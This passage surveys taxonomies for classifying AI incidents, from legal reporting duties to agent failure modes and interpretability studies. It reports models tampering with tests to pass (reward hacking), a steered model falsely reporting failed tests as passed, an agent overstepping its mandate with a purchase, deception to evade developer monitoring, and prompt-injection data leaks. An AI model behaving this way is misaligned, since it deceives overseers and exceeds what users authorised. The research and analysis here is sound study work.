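Legal definitions are narrow because they create duties. Under the EU AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days for anything else. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have tied safety incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

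These laws will add little to the public databases. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports, and that neither of the two American laws requires public disclosure.

California's deception clause is unusual because it describes the model's conduct instead of the damage. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. This is the entry in the table closest to a violation in human error taxonomies.

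### Harm taxonomies and the CSET framework

AIID hosts several taxonomies, which outside groups contribute and remain responsible for. Sidhu and colleagues divide them into harm taxonomies and cause taxonomies. CSET's framework is the main harm taxonomy.

Hoffmann and Frase define an AI harm by four elements: an entity, harm that it suffered or could plausibly have suffered, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi wasn't an AI harm because it lacked that link. The train had an AI system, but it hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after maintenance. The 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, was an AI harm because the car's model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her late.

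In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, CSET's coders placed 28 incidents in transport and storage, but only 21 of them met the definition of AI harm.

The framework also separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or distress. Hoffmann and Frase did this partly for consistency, because their coders agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more often about whether any intangible harm had occurred. In one case, a Scottish football club used an automatic camera that kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call this a nuisance, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

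A pure harm taxonomy can give the same codes to accidents that need different repairs. American investigators found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. If one of these crashes killed a pedestrian, it would get the same codes as the Uber crash for type of harm and sector, and probably for autonomy, since in both cases a person in the car was supposed to be watching. But the Uber car needed better recognition of pedestrians, and the other car needed to alert its driver sooner.

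### Goals, Methods and Failures

To separate such cases, someone has to classify their causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a scheme for doing this when the only evidence is a news story. The scheme, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), consists of three lists. Goals are what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition. Methods are the technologies it used, such as a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Failures are technical causes, such as concept drift, in which the world changes after training and the model becomes out of date.

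Suppose a newspaper reports that a translation app turned a greeting into a threat. The coder works through the lists in order:

1. The goal is translation, which is clear from the story.
2. The coder looks up earlier incidents that involved translation and sees which methods those systems used.
3. From these incidents, the story and general technical knowledge, the coder infers the likely method.
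4. The coder looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and method, and infers the likely technical failure.

The coder links each label to a passage in the story and explains the reasoning in a comment. The coder also marks the label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is only more likely than not. In the first batch of 41 incidents, 51 per cent of labels were "potential". Incidents had an average of 3.8 technical causes, compared with 1.2 goals.

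Marking uncertain labels as "potential" is GMF's best feature, and few other schemes for AI incidents have anything like it. Researchers can drop those labels and see whether a pattern remains. But the second and fourth steps carry a risk. If early coders guess that translation errors come from biased training data, later coders will see that guess in the records and may repeat it. After a few years, the database could show a strong association between translation and biased data that nobody has checked against a real system. Coders who consult the same earlier labels will also agree more often, whether or not the labels are right.

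Technical lists also go out of date quickly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of methods that predates transformers.

### MIT's two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues found that the lists they had collected mixed categories for how risks arise with categories for what goes wrong. They could not merge the two kinds, so they built a causal taxonomy and a domain taxonomy.

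The causal taxonomy has three fields. Entity records whether a human's or an AI system's decision or action causes the risk. Intent records whether the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each field has an "other" option for unclear cases.

The next table compares two uses of these fields. The first column of figures comes from a 2025 update of the preprint, which covered 1,612 risks. The second is calculated from the AI Incident Database's published counts for 988 of its incidents, which an automated system coded.

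| Field | Class | Published risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 39% | 28% |
| | AI | 41% | 71% |
| | Other | 20% | 1% |
| Intent | Intentional | 34% | 42% |
| | Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| | Other | 31% | 1% |
| Timing | Before deployment | 13% | 2% |
| | After deployment | 62% | 97% |
| | Other | 25% | 1% |

Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, without interpretation, so their figures reflect what experts write about. Experts described the AI as the cause of 41 per cent of the risks. The most common combination of cause, intent and timing was a deliberate human act after deployment (18 per cent of risks), followed by an unintended act by an AI after deployment (15 per cent).

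The "other" rows differ most. The human coders used "other" for a fifth to a third of the risks, and the automated system used it for about one incident in a hundred. News stories are rarely clear enough about who caused what to justify so low a rate, though they may be more specific than lists of risks. The 2026 version of the taxonomy defines "other" under entity to include harm from the interaction between people and AI. Under the older wording, which AIID still displays, a coder had little reason to choose "other" for a case in which a driver trusted a faulty autopilot, and would probably have blamed either the driver or the car.

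Only 2 per cent of incidents are recorded as occurring before deployment. That figure looks too low if AI accidents have latent conditions like those Reason described. It is low partly because the field records when a risk occurs, and a flaw from training usually does no harm until someone uses the system. Missing evidence probably explains the rest. Hoffmann and Frase observe that developers rarely publish details of how they built a system.

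The domain taxonomy has seven domains, which divide into 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Published risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 8% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 11% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 29% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | About 4% with the next row |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | See above |
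| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 26% |

Experts write a great deal about inequality, lost jobs and energy use, but these hardly appear in the incident records. Such harms don't happen on a particular day to a particular person, so journalists don't report them as events. The gap is therefore better evidence of the limits of incident databases than of which experts are right.

Sidhu and colleagues classify the domain taxonomy as a harm taxonomy, which is only roughly true. "Discrimination" and "misinformation" are kinds of harm, but "malicious actors" describes who caused the harm, and "lack of capability or robustness", the largest subdomain with 253 incidents, describes why it happened. When a face recognition system leads police to arrest the wrong man, a coder could reasonably code the incident as either unequal performance across groups or lack of robustness. The taxonomy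 has no rule for deciding whether the harm or the cause is more important.

### Six mechanisms of harm

Mia Hoffmann, one of the designers of the CSET framework, took a different approach in CSET's October 2025 study, examining the events that led from an AI system's deployment to harm. She found six ways this could happen.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
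| Misuse | A user does harm with a system against its developer's intentions | Users of the forum 4chan made hateful recordings in celebrities' voices |
| Attack | An attacker makes a system misbehave | Users wrote prompts that got around ChatGPT's safeguards |
| AI failure | A system makes an error, malfunctions, degrades or produces biased output | An Arkansas program miscalculated the home care of more than 19% of the people it covered |
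| Failure of human oversight | The people who should catch an error miss it | Software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still ruled more than half of those tests invalid |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but has harmful side effects where it is used | Gunfire detectors in Chicago sent police out about 70 times a day, which slowed their response to emergency calls |

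Hoffmann first derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already coded. Those incidents were not a random sample, and the database had grown by over half since she began, so the mechanisms might not have fitted the other incidents. She then drew 200 incidents at random and sorted them by mechanism.

AI failure was the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 incidents, someone intended harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether a developer had built a harmful system or a user had misused an ordinary one. The counts add up to more than 200 because an incident could have several mechanisms.

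The scheme is good for identifying remedies because each mechanism involves different people. Lawmakers can ban some harmful designs, developers can test for failures, and employers can check whether human reviewers ever overrule the software. The UK government used the English test results to cancel thousands of visas, but someone who looked at all the results together would have seen that the 97 per cent figure was absurd.

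The "AI failure" row is the most important for anyone interested in error, but it is the least informative because it combines slips, lapses, mistakes, outdated data and bias, which need different fixes. The Arkansas program mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy because of errors in its calculations, which someone could correct once a lawsuit had exposed them. A wrongful arrest after a false match by face recognition software may not involve a calculation error that someone could correct.

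### Whose intention do coders record?

CSET's scheme counts harm as intentional only if a person meant it, whether a developer, a user or an attacker. Hoffmann still found cases she could not settle. When Starbucks introduced scheduling software, workers got unpredictable shifts and incomes. She thought it unlikely that the company meant to cause hardship, but outsiders seldom see how companies make such decisions. In borderline cases, she presumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise.

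This rule is fair to the companies and probably helps coders agree. It also affects Hoffmann's conclusion that most incidents come from unintentional mechanisms, because some incidents are only presumed to be unintentional. The category also includes negligence and recklessness, although Hoffmann acknowledges that intention is a spectrum and suggests that future work divide it more finely. A third option such as "unclear" would have kept the presumed cases visible, as GMF's "potential" label does.

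By contrast, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview*, which uses language models to classify incidents, labels about half of those in AIID as intentional. The two projects use different definitions and cover different incidents, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from Hoffmann's presumption.

MIT's intent field counts a risk as intentional if it occurs as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but when the entity is an AI, it can also be unclear whose goal is meant. In the taxonomy's example of an intentional case, someone has programmed an AI to deceive, so the goal is the programmer's. In its example of an unintentional case, an AI "inadvertently" develops biases because its training data is incomplete, and the relevant goal could be the system's or its developer's.

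Suppose a chatbot flatters a lonely user to keep the conversation going. Two coders could both follow the definition and still classify this differently. One could mark it as intentional because the flattery served a goal the system had learned in training, while the other could mark it as unintentional because no one at the company wanted it.

The published totals show that this affects at least 127 incidents. Coders marked 416 incidents as intentional but put only 289 under "human" or "other", so even if all 289 were intentional, the remaining 127 must be labeled as both intentional and caused by an AI. Some of these may involve a system pursuing a harmful goal, and others may be fake videos that an AI generated for a person who intended harm. The labels don't distinguish these cases, which need different responses.

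Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides AI risks by what the system knew instead of what it intended. In misuse, a user deliberately gets a system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the system does harm without realising it. A fourth group, structural risks, covers harm from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The paper's definition of "mistake" is broader than Reason's because it also covers slips and lapses, in which an agent does harm without realising it.

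The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy. Ordinary testing and safety engineering should catch many mistakes in DeepMind's sense, but a system that knows what it is doing may behave well when tested. Knowledge is also somewhat easier to investigate than intention. A developer can look for evidence of knowledge in an agent's log or by rerunning the task, and so could apply DeepMind's categories to its own incidents, at least roughly. The editors of a public database mostly could not, because newspaper articles don't give them that evidence. California's deception clause depends on the same kind of evidence, which may be one reason the developer has the duty to report.

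### Do coders agree?

For most of these taxonomies, there is little public evidence about how often coders agree. CSET has two people code every incident independently, reviews the results and rechecks a random selection, which is more care than most projects take. But this process produces a single agreed label, so readers of the database can't see how often the two coders initially disagreed.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), one of the smaller studies of AI incidents, examined whether and how anyone stopped an AI system during an incident, and compared two coders' labels.

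| Decision | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary screen | 91% | 0.47 |
| How the system was stopped | 80% | 0.46 |
| Whether stopping it was feasible | 60% | 0.32 |

Kappa is low in the first row partly because nobody stopped the system in most incidents, which makes chance agreement high. The last row is more worrying because the coders disagreed on two incidents in five. They could often tell from a report what people did, but whether people could have done something else is a judgement about causes, and news stories seldom contain enough detail to make it.

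Coders can agree much more closely when the question is concrete or the records are good. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers reached a kappa of 0.89 on which work tasks an incident involved. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports the same figure for root causes, which are usually harder to code. But its coders were engineers with a company's internal records of 156 service failures. They chose among four causes, such as infrastructure or configuration, and had refined their rulebook on a trial batch. The check covered only 31 incidents, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 1. This suggests that people can code the causes of AI failures consistently if they have better records than newspaper articles.

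Coders can agree perfectly and still sort incidents inconsistently. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer independently coded 20 incidents and agreed on every one, for a kappa of 1.00. In two of the incidents, a model had invented legal advice or citations. Both coders agreed that the mechanism was hallucination, but they filed the incidents by their consequence, legal liability. They coded an error by a Waymo car by its cause instead. Their agreement shows that they shared a sense of whether cause or consequence was more important in each case. Someone who later searched the data for hallucinations would miss the two legal cases.

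### Language models as coders

Reading thousands of news stories takes people a long time, so many projects now use language models. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to identify how organisations responded to 1,060 AIAAIC incidents, for instance by apologising. On a sample of 200, three people agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time about the response and 90 per cent about who was involved. The model matched their labels 87 and 79 per cent of the time, respectively. These are raw percentages, not kappas, so they aren't corrected for chance agreement.

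The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that its tracker agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. This result is reassuring only if the experts agree well, and the initiative has not yet published the agreement figures. Mengesha and colleagues found that, on two questions, their model's decisions fell within the range of human coders' decisions, but they describe this as a sanity check because they had few comparisons.

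Another method is to compare the answers of several models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 security categories or "out of scope", and treated unanimous answers as the most reliable. The categories worked less well for the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, which read like journalism, than for technical security records. Unanimous answers can also be wrong, because language models often make the same errors. For example, if all three models take "the AI decided" literally in a headline, they will agree that the AI was the cause.

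### What the records leave out

Most taxonomies cover only part of the database they belong to. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had CSET codes, about a seventh of the number in the database by June 2026. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of AIID's taxonomies to the whole database. The MIT tracker, on a separate website, has now coded all the incidents by machine. Researchers who use the human-coded schemes to compare causes are often limited to the incidents someone had time to code.

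The recorded incidents are also a biased sample. In 2023, more than 99 per cent of AIID's reports were in English. Journalists prefer dramatic stories, so Hoffmann expects less dramatic side effects, like the Starbucks schedules, to be underrepresented in the database. Aviation still has this problem despite its long experience with incident reporting. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA warns users of its voluntary aviation reporting system not to use the reports to estimate how often events occur.

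These categories are difficult to use for prediction. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* shows that the share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and scams rose. The first share may have fallen because AI systems became more reliable, but it would also fall if such failures stayed as common while fraud grew, or if journalists lost interest in ordinary errors.

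Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by asking how often chatbots in the United States had encouraged users who were considering suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them. AIID had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but a few of the 2025 entries were general stories about many users. When a language model estimated the number of cases behind each entry, the 2025 total was between 10,014 and 110,025. The OECD monitor had eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

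The researchers then made a separate estimate from surveys, web traffic and figures that OpenAI had published. They estimated that the number of conversations with harmful responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Total conversations on the subject tripled over the same period, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the proportion with harmful responses fell from 60 to 33 per cent. The calculation assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the researchers gave only a 59 per cent probability that the trend has this shape. Still, neither database could have shown this trend, because incident databases count only failures.

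### Can several taxonomies coexist?

Sidhu and colleagues argue that definitions need a single standard but taxonomies do not. If two laws define "incident" differently, a company may have to report an event under one but not the other, and somebody eventually has to resolve the conflict. Two taxonomies, however, can answer different questions about the same event. AIID's founders planned for multiple taxonomies because they assumed that reasonable people may classify an incident differently.

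The two car crashes support this view. CSET's codes show that both killed a pedestrian, which a public health official might want to know. GMF codes would show that one car misjudged a pedestrian and that the other may have had a different technical fault. MIT's older entity field would work less well, because neither the car nor the driver is wholly responsible for a late handover to the driver. Someone designing a safer car would need the GMF codes, and someone deciding whether to regulate such cars would want both sets.

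But this defence applies only to differences between taxonomies, not to differences between coders who use the same one. If two coders give the flattering chatbot opposite codes for intent, they have answered the same question inconsistently, and adding another taxonomy won't help. A clearer field would fix this. For example, it could record separately what the developer, the user and the AI system were each trying to achieve, with "unknown" allowed for each.

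Using several taxonomies side by side also works only if their codes cover the same incidents. A researcher who wants to know which technical failures lead to physical injury needs a cause code and a harm code for each incident. MIT's tracker provides both for every incident in AIID, but the categories are broad and are assigned without access to logs. The CSET and GMF codes are more detailed but cover only the much smaller set of incidents that people have coded by hand.

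## What would a taxonomy designed for machines look like?

Someone could classify AI failures without borrowing from psychology by collecting records of failures and grouping similar ones, which gives categories that coders can recognise in a log or a news story. Or they could list the parts of an AI system and ask what can go wrong in each, which gives categories that help an engineer see where to look. Goals, Methods and Failures has the same aim, though its coders have to infer the causes from newspapers.

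### Grouping failures that look alike

Researchers who group failures usually read a batch of them, write a short description of each, and put similar descriptions together. They then test these groups on more failures, revising the groups until they find nothing new. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, two people started with 200 incidents and went through more than 16 rounds of revision. They split a category when its incidents differed in what the user could have done. So incidents where the user saw the problem too late to act are in a different category from those where the user's command to stop had no effect.

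The 12 resulting categories describe what a person could know, see, stop or undo, and the coding rules exclude guesses about the agent's intentions. Across all 695 incidents, the most common category was "boundary violation", in which the agent did more than the user thought they had asked for (261 incidents). The next most common were information whose origin the user couldn't trace (224) and errors that nobody noticed before they had effects (152). An incident can have several codes. One boundary violation occurred when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31. The label suggests requiring approval before the agent spends money, regardless of why it bought the eggs.

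The team checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies that the search missed about 230 in all. All 23 fitted an existing category, so a better search might change the counts without changing the list of categories.

MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, is based on logs instead of news stories. Paul and Nandy (2026) report in *Compound AI System Reliability* that MAST draws on more than 1,600 logs from seven software frameworks. It covers multi-agent systems, in which several language models work together. For example, one model might write code while another tests it. The 14 failure modes in MAST fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between the agents, and failures to verify the result or to stop at the right time.

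Paul and Nandy built their own taxonomy from 150 incidents in working systems, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. They sorted the incidents by where the failure began:

- retrieving documents (25 per cent);
- generating text (21 per cent);
- using tools (19 per cent);
- coordinating the steps (19 per cent);
- passing data between components (16 per cent).

These groups contain 23 modes, but eight of the modes have only 24 incidents between them, about three each, which is too few to say much about how common those eight are.

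The Agent Incident Registry gives each of its 487 records independent labels for who acted, how the event came to light, what the mechanism was, and whether anyone suffered real harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* reports real harm in 179 of the 202 cases that were either attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 cases that researchers had demonstrated or reported as vulnerabilities. If the registry counted all of these alike as incidents, the weaknesses that security researchers like to test would look like the main causes of harm.

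| Taxonomy | Evidence | Categories | Agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | More than 1,600 logs of multi-agent systems | 14 modes in three groups | Kappa 0.88 |
| Human-agent interaction failures | 695 incidents from two public databases | 12 modes in three stages | Kappa 0.74 to 0.93 for the modes |
| Production incidents | 150 reports with a documented root cause | 23 modes in five groups | Kappa 0.84 |
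| Agent Incident Registry | 487 public disclosures | Separate labels for role, disclosure, mechanism and outcome | Not measured |

These kappas are not directly comparable. The MAST figure came after repeated rounds of coding and comparison, and Paul and Nandy reached theirs after two rounds of reconciling disagreements, so both partly reflect discussion between the coders. The interaction study gives better evidence because its two coders labelled 139 incidents independently after the definitions were settled. However, they had also written the definitions, and coders who hadn't might agree less. In the registry, a second person checked every label but could see what the first had chosen, so its creators were right not to report an agreement figure.

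### Human words in machine taxonomies

Although these schemes started from records of machines, their names still use human words. MAST has categories for agents that "disobey" a specification, are "unaware" of when to stop, or withhold information. Paul and Nandy have a mode called "hallucination under noisy context", in which a model writes a fluent answer from irrelevant documents. Their "agent starvation" takes its name from an old computing term for a process that never gets the resources it needs, though it sounds human too.

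Such names do little harm if the definition specifies what a coder should look for in the log. They cause trouble when one name covers several failures with different causes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapted MAST for single agents that operate a computer through its screen, and had to split some of its modes. It split "step repetition" into one category for agents that fail to make a new plan and another for agents that ignore feedback. It also split "reasoning-action mismatch", MAST's nearest equivalent to a slip, into cases where the agent failed to locate the right thing on the screen and cases where it misused a tool.

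The choice of records also affects the categories. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared 397 failures described in academic papers with 1,196 from GitHub. The academic failures more often involved planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub failures mostly involved infrastructure, running tools and connecting to other services. Academics may write more about reasoning because it interests them, and programmers may report what they can see and repair, so neither source shows how often each failure happens.

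When they mapped their own 65 types onto MAST, 63 per cent of the GitHub failures were of types that MAST doesn't have. MAST covers coordination between agents in more detail, so the gap isn't a defect, but it shows that a taxonomy built from one kind of log can leave out most of what goes wrong elsewhere. Test suites have the same limitation. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, contains only attacks, so it covers none of the 92 failures in the Agent Incident Registry that involved no attacker.

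### Starting from the parts of the machine

A taxonomy of mechanisms can be drawn as a tree, with a branch for each place where a fault can arise. The top three branches in this table concern training, and the rest concern what happens when someone uses the model.

| Where the fault arises | Example | Human word it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The reversal curse | Forgetting |
| Objective | Reward hacking | Cheating |
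| Learned generalisation | Goal misgeneralisation | Disobedience |
| Text encoding | Miscounted letters | Carelessness |
| Context handling | A condition that drops out of a task | Absent-mindedness |
| Sampling | An improbable wrong word | A change of mind |
| Scaffold | A mismatched search index | Ignorance |
| Adversarial input | Prompt injection | Gullibility |

A model with the reversal curse can recall a fact in one direction but not the other, a weakness that persisted in Calderon and colleagues' 2026 tests. Models are trained to predict what comes next, so sentences that mention a band before the club where it first played strengthen the link from band to club much more than the link from club to band. The model may never have learned to produce the fact in the reverse order, so it would be misleading to say that it forgot.

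Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation are easy to confuse. In reward hacking, the objective itself is flawed, as when a developer who wants working code rewards a model for passing tests. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward can be right and the model still learns the wrong goal, because two goals led to the same behaviour in training. The standard example is an agent trained on a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent reaches the coin every time in training, but when someone moves the coin, the agent runs past it to the end. Nobody gave the agent an instruction that distinguished the coin from the end of the level, so it would be wrong to call this disobedience.

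Reward hacking persists. Vaid found it in the 2026 model gpt-5.6-luna, though never in Claude Opus 5.5. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to find in current models because a developer can't look up the goal a language model has learned, and a wrong goal may not show until circumstances change in a particular way.

Letter-counting errors look careless because a child could avoid them. Reasoning models can avoid them too, so newer models mostly risk making them when they answer without reasoning first.

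Context handling covers everything that determines what is in a model's input. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which agents acting for different people or companies had to work or negotiate together. The agents ran on 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When one agent passed part of a job to another, it frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened conditions such as a price ceiling. If the ceiling was dropped, the receiving agent couldn't have forgotten it, because it was never in that agent's input.

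Sampling errors will persist as long as operators let a program choose tokens at random. "A change of mind" describes them badly, because the model does not change between runs.

One of Paul and Nandy's incidents shows how a scaffold can produce wrong answers when the model is working normally and retraining it would not help. A company's system looked up documents by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. A scheduled job switched the documents to a new embedding program but left the users' questions on the old one. The two sets of numbers no longer matched, and average similarity scores fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned its usual number of documents, so the model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material for nine days until a user complained.

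Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an agent reads while doing another task. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything. A person who falls for a forged letter has a false belief about who wrote it. A language model receives its user's instructions and the email as one sequence of tokens, and only its trained behavior keeps them apart. That behavior still looks weak in newer models. No agent in any of the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

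### How to find the right branch

The tree is useful only if investigators can tell which branch a failure belongs to. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes changing one stage at a time and measuring whether errors become less common. The system's sensitivity to a change is

sensitivity = error rate before the change − error rate after it

Suppose a model miscounts the letters in 60 of 100 words. If we separate the letters with spaces, it gets 15 wrong, so its sensitivity to the encoding is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. If we set the temperature to zero, it gets 58 wrong, for a sensitivity of 0.02. If we insert a correct spelling into its reasoning, it gets 10 wrong, for a sensitivity of 0.50.

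These invented figures add up to 0.97, more than the original error rate of 0.60, because separating the letters and spelling out the word fix many of the same errors. The figures therefore can't be each stage's share of the errors. This is why Boman warns that a positive result doesn't show that a stage is the only root cause. It does show what would help, which is often what an engineer needs to know.

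Boman also argues that tokenisation hides letters less completely than people tend to think. If "strawberry" arrives as "straw" and "berry", a model could in principle have learned that the first contains one R and the second two, and add them up. A study he cites found that errors depended more on a word's length and repeated letters than on how common the word was. He has reported no experiments of his own so far, but other work supports his caution. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found that small models failed at a simple counting task even though the correct count was present in their activations. One block of the network responded to the format of the question and replaced the right count with a fixed wrong one, so blaming the encoding would have been a mistake, at least for that task.

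Boman's method applies only after training. Testing the three training branches requires retraining a model with different data or a different reward, which outsiders can seldom afford for a large model. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give an example on mathematical problems. They noticed that the updates to a model's parameters changed direction much more in training runs that led to reward hacking than in clean runs. When they restricted the updates to directions taken from clean training, the model started exploiting shortcuts later and kept more of its real ability, but the reward was still flawed.

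### Can interpretability supply the classes?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its activations and parameters. If each type of failure had its own internal signature, they could classify failures by signature instead of arguing about names. Current taxonomies are far from this. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out that even AgentBench, one of the few agent benchmarks with a structured list of failures, records symptoms such as "invalid format" but not the computation that produced them.

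The most detailed attempt so far concerns reward hacking. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had three open models write stories about 50 everyday tasks going well or badly. None of the stories mentioned cheating. For each model, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the stories that went well from those for the stories that went badly, and they call the resulting direction "task badness".

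To check what the direction measured, they told the models that a fix had failed a given number of times and that the test had taken a given number of seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but didn't respond the same way to the number of seconds.

They then gave the models programming tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose over the ten turns before the model tampered with a test, and hardly changed in runs where it didn't cheat. But cheating didn't become certain at any level, and 73 per cent of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

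The more important experiment changed the activations directly. On one task, Qwen cheated in 97 per cent of runs. Subtracting the task-badness direction while the model worked reduced this, with different side effects at different strengths:

| Strength of the change | Runs that cheated | Replies that noticed the contradictory tests, in honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
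| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At the lowest of these strengths, the model still identified the tests as impossible but kept trying honest repairs for longer. At the highest, it stopped cheating because it no longer detected that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even just after receiving a message that the test had failed. The change had replaced reward hacking with a failure to read test results, but it would look like a complete success to someone who checked only the cheating rate.

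On another task, adding the direction raised cheating from 41 to 87 per cent, so it seems to help cause the behaviour in Qwen, but that isn't enough to make it a category. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was just as high in honest failures as in runs that cheated. In Gemma-4-31B, it rose before cheating on the programming tasks but not on a business task, where most runs that cheated did so after at most one rejection. Reward hacking may therefore have several internal causes, including repeated failure.

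*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports a similar complication. Its direction separated passages in which a model cheated from passages in which it decided not to. Pushing the model away from cheating also made it more likely to stop and submit a solution that didn't work, which makes sense because most of the honest passages ended with the model giving up. A developer would probably prefer an honest failure to a fake success, but might also want the model to make more attempts before submitting.

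Attempts to find a signature for hallucination have given conflicting results. *H-Neurons* (2025) reported that the activity of less than 0.1 per cent of the neurons in the relevant layers predicted hallucination across different subjects. It linked these neurons to over-compliance, a tendency to supply whatever the user asked for.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested that claim on five small models and six subjects. A detector trained and tested on the same subject had a 78 per cent chance of ranking a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. When it was tested on a different subject, the chance fell to 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination is not a single mechanism.

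That conclusion is probably right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including misjudging the tone of a financial news item and overlooking a security flaw in code. Few people would call either a hallucination. The detectors may have failed to transfer because the researchers had put several kinds of error under one label. That is a good reason to split the label, but it isn't evidence of how many mechanisms there are.

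Detecting a failure is also easier than preventing it. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), neurons that helped detect false medical answers gave little control over the answers' accuracy. Changing those neurons more strongly didn't reliably raise or lower it. Such neurons could still be useful for flagging false answers, but they don't show how to prevent them.

Machine errors may not fall into sharply separated types. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) describes the errors that LLaVA, a model that can name pictures, made when researchers disturbed its internal workings. They included all eight types in a naming test for people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. The types blended into each other as the disturbance changed. Because the damage was artificial, these errors may not resemble those of an undamaged model.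 Still, they suggest that human categories can describe a model's output quite well even when they don't correspond one to one with anything inside the model.

### Objections to classifying by mechanism

Sidhu and colleagues pointed out that lists of technologies go out of date, and the same is true of parts of the tree, because mechanisms change. If developers switch to models that read raw bytes, tokenization errors will disappear, and the branch for text encoding may become nearly empty. Broad stages such as "training data" and "scaffold" should last longer than the names of particular techniques, because almost any system that learns from data and uses tools will have these stages. However, engineers learn less about what to fix from a broad stage than from a specific technique.

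A more serious problem is that many failures have several causes. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts read the logs of failed tasks and mark each step that had contributed to the failure. The experts disagreed about the failing steps in up to about 60 per cent of cases. Often they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first.

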